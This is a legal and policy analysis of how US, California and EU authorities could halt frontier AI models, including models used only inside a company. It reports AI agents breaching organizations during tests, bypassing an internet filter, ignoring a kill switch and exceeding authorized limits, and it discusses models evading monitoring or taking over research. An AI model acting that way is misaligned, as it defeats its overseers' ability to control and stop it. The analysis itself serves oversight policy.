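The FTC opened an investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. A senior official said in ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that the investigation concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers. The FTC had also investigated OpenAI in 2023 over ChatGPT's false statements about real people and the company's handling of personal data. No public enforcement action followed.

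On 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. It asked for privacy policies, marketing materials, and documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Marketing materials are relevant because a deception case compares what a company told the public with what it knew. Twelve days later, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

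An FTC spokesperson told Axios that people at other AI companies received similar demands. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that the investigation also covers METR, a research group that both companies have used to study incidents involving their agents. The FTC could use METR's records to check the companies' accounts without relying on an employee to come forward.

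By 4 November, the FTC had announced no legal action, and no later step appears to be public. It also had not said whether it had found any violations, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026). Anthropic warned in the documents for its stock-market listing that the outcome of the investigation could force changes to the design of its models.

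FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson told Reuters that logs showed the systems in the incidents had been following instructions and not acting on their own, and that companies must answer for the harm their chatbots do. His comments support a case against a careless company more than an emergency request based on the danger that a model will escape everyone's control.

### Can the Defense Production Act forbid a release?

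The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President direct private industry for national defence. The act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so the act might cover a model that could shut down power stations.

President Biden used the Defense Production Act in October 2023 to make developers report on their most powerful models. The reporting threshold was 10^26 operations, the same figure California later chose for SB 53. Companies had to tell the government about their training runs, their safety test results and how they protected model weights from theft. The order did not require them to wait for a reply before releasing a model. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

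Officials usually invoke the Defense Production Act to get more of something. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its models to the military without the company's restrictions. The Pentagon instead labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

The act also lets the President "allocate materials, services, and facilities". Under Commerce Department regulations, an allocation order can require a company to stop producing something or prohibit a particular use of its facilities. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power early in the Covid-19 pandemic to restrict exports of masks and gloves.

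An order against a frontier model would probably target computing power. The President could direct cloud companies not to supply it for a named training run, or for serving a named model to the public. But before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the President must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption.

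Advanced AI chips are scarce, so such a finding is conceivable. But if the real purpose were to keep a dangerous model from the public, the company could argue that the government was misusing a law about shortages. The pandemic order kept masks in the US because hospitals needed them, whereas an order covering these chips would not save them for a more urgent use unless the military wanted them.

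The criminal fine is at most $10,000, which is small for a company of this size, but the people responsible could go to prison for up to a year. The government can also ask a court for an injunction. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them every few years, so officials would need to check that they were still in force.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the law behind most US sanctions. To use it, the President must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from outside the US. He can then prohibit a wide range of transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. He could do both on the same day without a judge's approval.

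A model built in San Francisco is not a foreign threat merely because it is dangerous. The case for a foreign threat would be stronger if an employee reported that Chinese intelligence officers had stolen the model's weights, or that a foreign government was using the model to attack American hospitals. The President could then ban the foreign group from dealing with the developer. A complete halt would go further than the threat required, because most of the model's users would have no connection to the threat.

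The government might argue that foreign investment satisfies the second condition, since several frontier developers have foreign investors and courts have read "any interest" broadly in sanctions cases. But it would still have to meet the first condition, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court rejected one broad reading of IEEPA when it held that the act does not authorize tariffs.

IEEPA also exempts personal communications and "informational materials" such as films and publications. In 2020, federal judges relied partly on these exemptions to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answers are informational materials too.

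Foreign software is an easier target. In 2024, the Commerce Department used rules based on IEEPA to ban US sales of antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company. It could consider a similar ban on a Chinese chatbot. For an insider at an American developer, the June export-control order is the more realistic precedent, because export law doesn't require the danger to originate abroad.

### Testing by agreement

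The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has much of the government's expertise in testing frontier models but cannot order a developer to do anything. It is part of the Commerce Department, which founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It tests models before and after release under agreements with their developers. If a company refused access or ignored a bad result, CAISI could only complain, publish its findings or tell another agency.

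CAISI is in the same department as BIS, the export-control bureau, so it could matter a great deal if CAISI passes a report on to BIS. An employee who reports to CAISI therefore has reason to mention any danger from foreign users.

An employee might also know that managers gave CAISI a safer version of the model than the one they planned to sell. Knowingly misleading a federal agency about something important is a crime. A prosecution would not stop the model's release, but officials who learned of the deception beforehand would have a strong reason to look for a way to delay it.

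### A voluntary accord and a new task force

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed what the White House called an accord on "super intelligence". The companies committed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson described the commitments as voluntary, ABC News reported, and Trump said they were "morally" binding. If a company broke them, that would not give any agency the power to order a halt.

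The FTC might still be able to use the accord. If a company tells customers that it follows the accord but an employee shows that the company never appointed the auditor, the claim could be deceptive. The FTC has brought many cases like this against companies that falsely claimed to follow Privacy Shield, a voluntary programme for transferring personal data from Europe.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days after the signing. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. The three other leaders are Ferguson and senior officials from the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. Trump has not said what powers it will have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*.

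The Force's first task is to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and the role the government should play. The report would be due in early February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. The Force will also review how companies report breaches and recommend better ways to respond under "existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, which cites the charter as reported by the Wall Street Journal.

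According to Infobae, which cites Axios, the Force has already told every AI company to report safety incidents immediately. The legal basis for this instruction is unclear. A presidential announcement cannot give a task force new power over private companies, so the Force would have to act through agencies that already have that power. Ferguson's membership connects it directly to the FTC, and Clayton could quickly bring an insider's warning to the President.

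### What the bills in Congress would add

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced on 29 September 2025, would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme for the most advanced AI systems. Developers would have to take part and hand over information about their systems' training and design. Nobody could deploy such a system without complying, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

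The bill's ban is weaker than it sounds, because the developer has to take part in the programme but its model does not have to pass the tests. If the department's tests showed that a model could help design a pathogen, the developer would still have met its obligation by allowing them. The department would send Congress recommendations for future oversight, but it could not forbid the release itself.

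Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) also says the department lacks regulatory power, but predicts that the duty to provide information, backed by such heavy fines, would grow into active regulation. Supporters could welcome that, because the government would learn how to test models before deciding what to ban. Critics could say that Congress should openly vote for a licensing system if it wants one.

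The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and has not passed either chamber. The Lobby News' tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, lists hearings in a different committee, Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *Frontier Act section by section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. In an emergency, the Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. An employee's documents might be enough to support that determination.

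A provisional order could last about 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. A company that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill would also address the problem of companies writing their own safety rules. According to amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed outside organization to judge whether their published safety framework was adequate.

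*National AI Rules* opposes much of this design. It warns that a shortage of licensed assessors could delay new competitors for months and have the same effect as a ban. It also objects that the bill restricts court review of provisional orders, though the bill preserves constitutional claims. The second objection is more serious for emergency orders, because an administration in a dispute with a developer could take the developer's model offline for weeks before a court had fully examined the evidence. Requiring a written finding would still improve on the process that Anthropic complained about in June.

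*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, argues that the threshold for orders is too high. Developers would have to report a loss of control even if it had caused no harm, but the Secretary could issue an order only if a catastrophe were imminent. A developer might therefore have to report an agent's escape from a test, like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack, without the Secretary being able to order a suspension.

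| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Nobody directly, but deployment without joining the testing programme would be illegal | Failure to comply with the programme |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable and imminent danger above a high threshold |
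| AI Agent Accountability Act | A court, at the request of the US or a state attorney general | A hacking offence, or an attempt or conspiracy to commit one |

Anthropic's draft bill would create a power to halt a model, but no other federal agency could halt a model's development, deployment or internal use on its own, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The Commerce Department would also need a judge's approval, so it presumably could not repeat the order it gave Anthropic in June. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that change, but there is also a good public-interest argument for it, because a judge would test the government's evidence before millions of people lost access. Anthropic says the draft reflects policies it has advocated since June.

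Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would let attorneys general sue to block companies whose agents commit hacking offences. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that developers could be liable if they failed to install reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. An employee's warning to managers would be good evidence of what a company knew. Because the bill addresses hacking, it would not help against a model whose danger is biological.

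Senate negotiators tried to combine some of these ideas. They discussed a duty to take reasonable precautions and a role for federal courts when the government wants to block a release, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Members of Congress also disagree about whether a federal law should override state laws such as SB 53.

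President Trump says existing powers are adequate and that heavy regulation would help China. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but with 56 senators and at least 259 representatives, they would need about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to override a veto. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic author, was already rewriting the bill in November and might go ahead without her Republican co-author, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

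## Can anyone stop a model that is used only inside the company?

Usually, only the company can. Neither California nor the EU has clearly empowered any authority to make a developer stop using its own unreleased model. In June 2026, a US export-control order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from two models, and in September Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models. In the other known halts to training and internal use in 2026, the companies themselves decided when to stop and when to start again.

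### Why internal use matters

A developer's staff often work with a stronger model than the public can use. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release, according to Pistillo's *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal study he updated in May 2026. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 also appear to have been used internally before release. Pistillo cites a METR report that put the best internal models about two months ahead of the best public ones, on average, in early 2026. A law that applies only from release does not cover this period, or any model that the company never releases.

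Employees may use an internal model for legal work, personnel matters or ordinary programming, but safety researchers worry most about its use in AI research, where it helps design and train its successor. OpenAI aimed to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that it reached that goal by the company's own measurements. The system does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and people still set the priorities. If models take over more of this work, their abilities could grow faster than people can check them.

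A model can be more dangerous inside the company than after release, because it may need access to the company's source code, computing power and information about the systems that monitor it to be useful in research. A ban on OpenAI's next release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents involved came from an internal test.

Outsiders are unlikely to notice a danger from a model that is used only inside the company. The model has no customers to complain about it, and independent researchers can test it only if the company lets them. An employee may therefore be an authority's only source of information. The authority may also have fewer powers than it would after a release.

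### When does the AI Act apply to internal use?

The AI Act applies to an AI system once a company places it on the market or puts it into service, and putting into service includes supplying it for the company's "own use in the Union". A developer that turns an unreleased model into a coding assistant and gives it to staff in Dublin has arguably put a system into service. For the model itself, the Act mentions only placing on the market.

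This difference matters because the duties aimed at catastrophic risk apply to models. According to Recital 97, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a developer that builds its model into its own system and puts that system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. A recital is an introductory passage that helps courts interpret a law but is not an operative rule.

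The recital then makes an exception for a model used in "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A program that sorts the company's old meeting notes might qualify, but a coding assistant that helps build its public chatbot might not, since the company could need the assistant to provide the chatbot.

Under the next sentence of the recital, models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) combines the two sentences, so the exception for internal processes covers only models without systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations of training computation, a tenth of SB 53's threshold for a frontier model. On this reading, developers of the strongest models can hardly ever use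 the exception.

The Commission's more recent FAQ is less definite. It says that placing a model on the market includes internal use that is essential for a product or service, or that affects the rights of people in the EU, but it does not repeat that the exception is unavailable for models with systemic risk.

### Two exemptions for research

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts AI that a company has specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. Pistillo considers this exemption narrow. Employees use a general-purpose model for many things, so it rarely has a sole purpose. Recital 25 also distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which the Act covers once the system is in service.

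The Act defines neither kind of research, so Pistillo borrows definitions from the EU's chemicals law. Under that law, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes improving a production process. By analogy, a model that researchers deliberately train to deceive, in order to study deception in a closed environment, would count as scientific research, but a model used to train the company's next product more efficiently would not.

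Pistillo accepts that the analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous but still scientific, and under the EU's privacy law, whether work counts as research does not depend on its size. A discovery about how models learn may also start as pure science and end up in a product the next year.

Article 2(8) gives developers a better argument because it exempts research, testing and development on a model before the company places it on the market, or on a system before the company puts it into service. It is unclear which stages of training the exemption covers, and testing and use often overlap. Pistillo quotes Anthropic as saying that, late in training, it deployed versions of Opus 4.6 "for provisional internal use and evaluation". A developer could call that testing, but the AI Office could reply that employees were already relying on the model for their work.

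| How the company uses an unreleased frontier model | Best argument that the AI Act applies | Best argument that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in Dublin use it to write code for a public chatbot | The system is in service in the EU and helps to provide a product | The model itself has not reached any market |
| Staff in San Francisco use it, and nothing it produces reaches the EU | The company may plan to release it in the EU | Nobody is using it in the EU |
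| It designs the company's next commercial model, and staff in the EU use the results | This is product-oriented research | The work is still development before release |
| Researchers study a deliberately deceptive version in isolation | Staff may also use it for other work | Its sole purpose is scientific research |
| The company is still training it | Some duties begin with training | Article 2(8) exempts development |

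### Who thinks that the Act covers internal use?

Apollo Research, an organization that studies deceptive AI, supports the broader reading. It finds the argument for excluding internal models unpersuasive because frontier developers generally connect a model to tools and permissions before using it. Apollo argues that this creates a system, so recital 97 treats the model as placed on the market. Pistillo makes the same argument at greater length, though he calls the overall question open.

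He adds that the narrower reading would be odd, because the Act could then cover a weak, specialized system that a company uses internally but not a far more capable general-purpose one.

The narrower reading follows the articles more closely. Legislators used the phrase "putting into service" for systems but left it out for models. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Most people would not say a company has put something on the market by letting its own engineers use it, and Pistillo admits this is a difficulty.

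Relying on recital 97 has another weakness. When discussing a different recital, Pistillo cites EU judgments under which a recital cannot override the articles. A developer could cite the same judgments to argue that recital 97 cannot add internal models to an article that leaves them out. The AI Office would have to answer that the recital only explains what "placing on the market" means.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not settle the matter. The Commission says it will base enforcement on them, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

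The broader reading seems stronger when employees in the EU use a finished model for everyday work. It is weaker for training and genuine tests, which the Commission reportedly plans to leave alone unless a model escapes and affects the EU market. Even if the AI Office won the argument about everyday use, a developer might avoid the Act by removing the model from its European offices. It would also need to keep the system's output out of the EU, because Article 2(1)(c) covers foreign systems whose output people use there.

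### Duties that begin before release

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10^25 threshold. Companies plan their computing budgets well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run. The Commission could hear about a model before training starts. The developer must state how much computation it expects to use and how it made the estimate, but it does not have to describe any danger.

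If a company fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model as having systemic risk and fine the company. But the Commission's General FAQ describes the duty to notify as applying to models "to be placed on the EU market". A developer could therefore say that it had nothing to notify because it meant to keep the model for itself. An employee with a launch schedule or a sales presentation could show that the developer planned to put the model on the market.

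The duties to assess and reduce systemic risks also apply before release. In the Commission's interpretation, a model's lifecycle begins with the main training run, and the developer must manage the risks throughout it. Later versions the developer makes from the same run are still the same model, so a company cannot restart the process by renaming an internal version.

The Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that companies can use to show compliance, is more specific. According to Pistillo, companies that sign its safety chapter promise to:

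- continue developing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable;
- describe in a report how they have used the model, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models;
- outline how they intend to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI.

The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. The AI Office says in a statement on its enforcement powers that most of the relevant companies have signed the Code.

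The promise to stop if the risks are unacceptable comes close to a rule against dangerous internal use, but the company itself judges whether the risks are unacceptable. An insider's evidence would be strongest if the company had already found the risk unacceptable and continued anyway. The Code is voluntary, so to fine a signatory that broke its promise, the Commission would have to show that the company had also broken the AI Act.

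### Could the AI Office enforce these duties before release?

The Commission's power to act depends partly on whether the company later releases the model in the EU. If it does, the Commission can argue that the risk duties applied from the start of training, and could punish a failure that occurred months before the release. If the company never releases the model, the Commission must first establish that internal use brings the model under the Act. So when an employee warns the Office during training, the Office may not yet be confident that it can act, even if the failure is real.

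The available orders also fit internal use poorly. A developer asked under Article 93 to withdraw or recall an unreleased model could comply without changing anything, because no customer has it.

A request to reduce systemic risk might work better. After evaluating a model, the Commission could ask the developer to disconnect it from the internet or stop it from changing its own monitoring software. Article 93 does not explicitly limit such measures to released models. The developer would still argue that the Act does not apply, and the text gives that argument some support. No such request is publicly known.

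### What California can do about internal use

SB 53 explicitly covers internal use. It defines catastrophic risk to include risks from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, according to the text in AGORA. The act therefore protects a covered employee from retaliation for reporting a grave danger from a model, even if the company never intends to sell it.

The act also requires a large frontier developer to review its safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company. The developer's frontier AI framework must describe how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model might get around the company's oversight. The framework must also explain how the company protects the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering, including by its own staff.

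Promises about internal use can be easier to enforce than promises about a release. Suppose a company's framework requires a safety review before employees use a model extensively, and an engineer knows that hundreds of them have used a new model for four months without that review. The company has already broken its promise, so the Attorney General does not have to wait for the release to act. The company might dispute the word "extensively", which SB 53 does not define, but that would be difficult after four months of use by hundreds of employees.

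Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A developer may choose another reasonable schedule if it tells OES in writing, so an annual summary might be lawful. A model could go from its first internal test to its release between two summaries.

OES can read the summaries but has no power to reject them or ask a court to intervene. SB 53 expressly allows OES to share critical safety incident reports and covered employees' reports with other parts of government, but that provision does not include internal-risk summaries. A cautious official who received an alarming summary might therefore want legal advice before sending it to the Attorney General. An employee who reports directly to the Attorney General avoids this problem.

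The public will learn very little from this system. The internal-risk summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and OES must limit access to staff who need the information. From 2027, OES will publish anonymized reports about critical safety incidents, but the act does not require it to publish anything about the summaries. A company also does not have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally.

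If a company fails to send a summary or breaks the internal-use rules in its framework, SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek only its usual penalty. To stop the company from using the model, he would have to base a claim under the Unfair Competition Law on the violation and ask a judge to forbid further use until the company completes the missing review. This route is untested, but it may be California's best chance of halting a model's use inside a company.

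### Two tools that reach inside a company

Two other legal tools could affect unreleased models more directly. The Commerce Department has used one, and Florida has so far only asked a court for the other.

| | Export-control order | Injunction against development |
|---|---|---|
| Example | The June 2026 Commerce order to Anthropic | Florida's September 2026 motion against OpenAI |
| Who decides | The department | A judge |
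| Who must stop | Foreign employees without a licence | The company |
| What can continue | Work by US citizens and permanent residents | Possibly the use of models that already exist |
| Status | The department lifted it on 30 June | No public ruling |

The export-control order is much faster, but it reaches only foreign staff, so it becomes less useful as companies automate their research. If American employees supervise thousands of AI agents, removing a few foreign colleagues does not stop the agents, because an agent is not a foreign person under export law.

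An injunction could apply to everyone in the company, but whether it covered internal use would depend on its wording. Florida's request is about "developing" models, and OpenAI could argue that an employee who uses a finished model to write software is not developing one. A judge who wanted to stop internal use would need to name the model and the prohibited uses, and say whether safety testing could continue.

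Someone would then have to check that the company had obeyed. Users notice when a company takes down a public chatbot, but a court would need computer logs, a technical expert or a witness to find out whether engineers were still running an internal model. The employee whose report began the case could help again at this stage.

### The companies paused their own work

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach the "critical" level of cyber capability. It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).

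Eleven days later, after the Hugging Face attack had become public, OpenAI announced a wider pause. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company had stopped part of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and learns from a score. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

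On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A month later, the company reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

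OpenAI's broadest pause came in September. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September, it had said it would also pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

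Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* adds that one agent did not respond when the company activated a "kill switch". The article gives no further details, so this is thin evidence. If it is accurate, a company could be legally ordered to stop a model and be technically unable to do so.

On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Shelving a release does not by itself stop employees from using the model.

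| Date in 2026 | What the company stopped | Trigger or context | What has resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI: internal Astra work without strengthened controls | Possible critical cyber capability | Astra's release began on 3 September |
| 18 August | OpenAI: some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest planned run | The Hugging Face attack | The largest run restarted on 28 August |
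| 31 August | Anthropic: external cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Break-ins during tests | The training pause lasted several weeks |
| 25 September | OpenAI: other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | An agent's escape from internet controls, by one account | No restart appeared to be public by early October |
| 28 September | OpenAI: the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Failure to stay within authorized limits | No new release date appeared to be public by early October |

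The dates are those of the announcements or reports, and some of the pauses began earlier.

These pauses show that a developer can act within days, without first having to agree with a regulator on what the law covers. But each company chose which work to stop and what would count as safe enough to resume. A company that expects its rivals to continue also has a strong commercial reason to keep a pause short.

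A public promise to pause gives authorities something to investigate. If OpenAI secretly continued the training it claimed to have stopped, California could argue that it had made a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. An employee with training logs could provide the proof, and the state could then seek a penalty under SB 53. OpenAI would still be free to announce that the pause was over.

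### Proposals to cover internal use

Some researchers asked for earlier checks well before the incidents of 2026. Lawrence Chan of METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a safety test just before release comes too late, because by then someone may have stolen the model, an employee may have misused it, or the model may have acted against the company's wishes. Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research proposed in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that companies extend their safety frameworks to internal use and control who may use a model and for what.

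In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to the idea and that Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators whose careers do not depend on the company might find it easier than employees to report a danger. They would still need an authority that could act on the report, unless the company gave them a veto.

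The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary stop a model used only inside the company if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That condition fits an agent about to attack a power grid better than a model gradually taking over a company's research. A gradual takeover might not look imminent until the company had lost the ability to control the model.

The European Commission could update its guidelines without new legislation. It could say, for example, that giving an unreleased model to most of a company's European staff counts as placing it on the market. Companies would know what to expect, although the Court of Justice could still disagree.

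Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that California will need to respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research. They add that a state may lock in rules that do not work if it acts too early, but that the danger may already be serious if it waits for clear evidence. Better reports on internal use could provide some of that evidence if companies describe what their models do and not just the procedures for approving them.

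Amodei also proposed that leading US developers slow down together. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed the idea; Nvidia sells chips to these developers and has a financial interest in their growth. According to Tom's Hardware, Huang said that laboratories should shut down if their experiments are unsafe, and that developers already face enormous liability for damage. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it applies mainly after harm has occurred and leaves each company to judge whether its own experiment is safe.

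A badly written power over internal use could also do damage. Engineers have to run a model to find its faults, and the model runs constantly during reinforcement learning. A complete ban could therefore stop the work needed to make the model safe. Inspectors would also see valuable trade secrets, and each additional person with access to the weights would increase the risk of theft.

A law could reduce the first problem by restricting what an internal model can reach. Regulators might let researchers study the model on isolated computers, provided it cannot use the internet, change its monitoring or start new training runs. In its September pause, OpenAI similarly stopped its most capable models from using tools. The rule would need precise definitions, because a model with access only to the company's own code could still hide a flaw in the next model.

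## What could a company argue in court against a halt?

A company could argue that a halt restricts free speech, that the authority has no power to order it, or that officials gave the company no fair chance to respond. The arguments about power and procedure would usually be stronger than the one about speech. Winning on procedure might only delay the halt, though, because the authority could correct its mistake and issue the same order again.

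No US court appears to have decided whether a government can halt a frontier model. Anthropic negotiated an end to the June export-control order, and Florida's request about OpenAI has produced no public ruling. Lawyers would have to rely on older cases about encryption, bomb designs and a bookshop, and on two conflicting 2026 rulings about the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

### Is releasing a model a form of speech?

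The First Amendment's protection is strongest against prior restraints, which are orders that forbid speech before it happens. A company would argue that a model consists of code and produces text, so an order against its release is a prior restraint.

A company's best authority is *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999). Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, but export rules required him to get a licence first. A federal appeals panel held that the code was protected expression because cryptographers use code to exchange ideas. It found the licensing rules unconstitutional because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion and applicants too few safeguards. A company could make a similar argument against the June order to Anthropic, which also required a licence without giving a standard for granting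 one.

*Bernstein* gives a company less support than it appears to. The appeals court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The panel had also ruled only on source code, which people can read, while a model's weights are billions of numbers that a person can't understand by reading them.

The government's best reply is that it can regulate what code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order barring a website from posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function.

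A model's answers look more like speech than its weights do. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company over her teenage son's suicide. The federal judge said she was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

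Users' rights may be the company's better argument, because a halt could cut off millions of people. But in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban an app with about 170 million American users unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed that the law burdened speech but upheld it because Congress was worried about China collecting Americans' data, not about any message. A government that halted a model for its hacking abilities could similarly argue that it was not targeting speech. It would have a harder time defending the halt without a specific law like the one Congress passed against TikTok.

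If the danger lies in the information itself, the closest case is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). A federal judge barred a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, because publication could cause grave and irreparable harm and the Atomic Energy Act specifically allowed an injunction. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information, so no appeals court approved the order. The Act covers nuclear secrets, so a government worried about pathogens would need another legal basis.

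California and Florida both rely on public nuisance law, and the Supreme Court has ruled both for and against free-speech challenges to nuisance orders. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), it struck down an order closing a scandal-mongering newspaper as a nuisance. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), it held that the First Amendment did not stop New York from closing a bookshop where prostitution took place, because the reason for the closure was unrelated to selling books.

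An order halting an agent that breaks into computers is more like the bookshop case, because the agent does harm whether or not anyone reads what it writes, while an order about what a chatbot tells people is closer to *Near*. An insider's evidence of hacking would therefore cause an authority fewer constitutional problems than evidence of dangerous answers. With evidence of dangerous answers, the authority would have a stronger case for a filter on specific topics than for a ban on the whole model.

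Training is the hardest activity to call speech, because nobody outside the company receives anything from it. The company could cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court said that both creating and spreading information are speech. The government could answer that it may restrict a dangerous experiment even if the researchers hope to learn something from it.

### Can one state stop a model everywhere?

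The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have inferred that a state cannot regulate business that happens entirely elsewhere. In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a Connecticut law that in effect controlled beer prices in neighbouring states. If a Florida judge ordered a company to stop training a model in Texas, the company could cite *Healy* to challenge the order.

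The state's best reply is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states. A state can therefore set conditions for products sold within its borders, even if a company finds it easier to change the product everywhere. California also has an advantage against OpenAI and Anthropic because both are headquartered in San Francisco, so much of the conduct is local.

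The company could also argue preemption, meaning that federal law overrides state law. Congress had not passed a general law displacing state AI rules by early December 2026, so the company would have to show that the state's law conflicts with an existing federal statute. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from many claims over content that others provide. It is a poor defence for a chatbot that composes its own answers, and it is barely relevant to claims over an agent's hacking.

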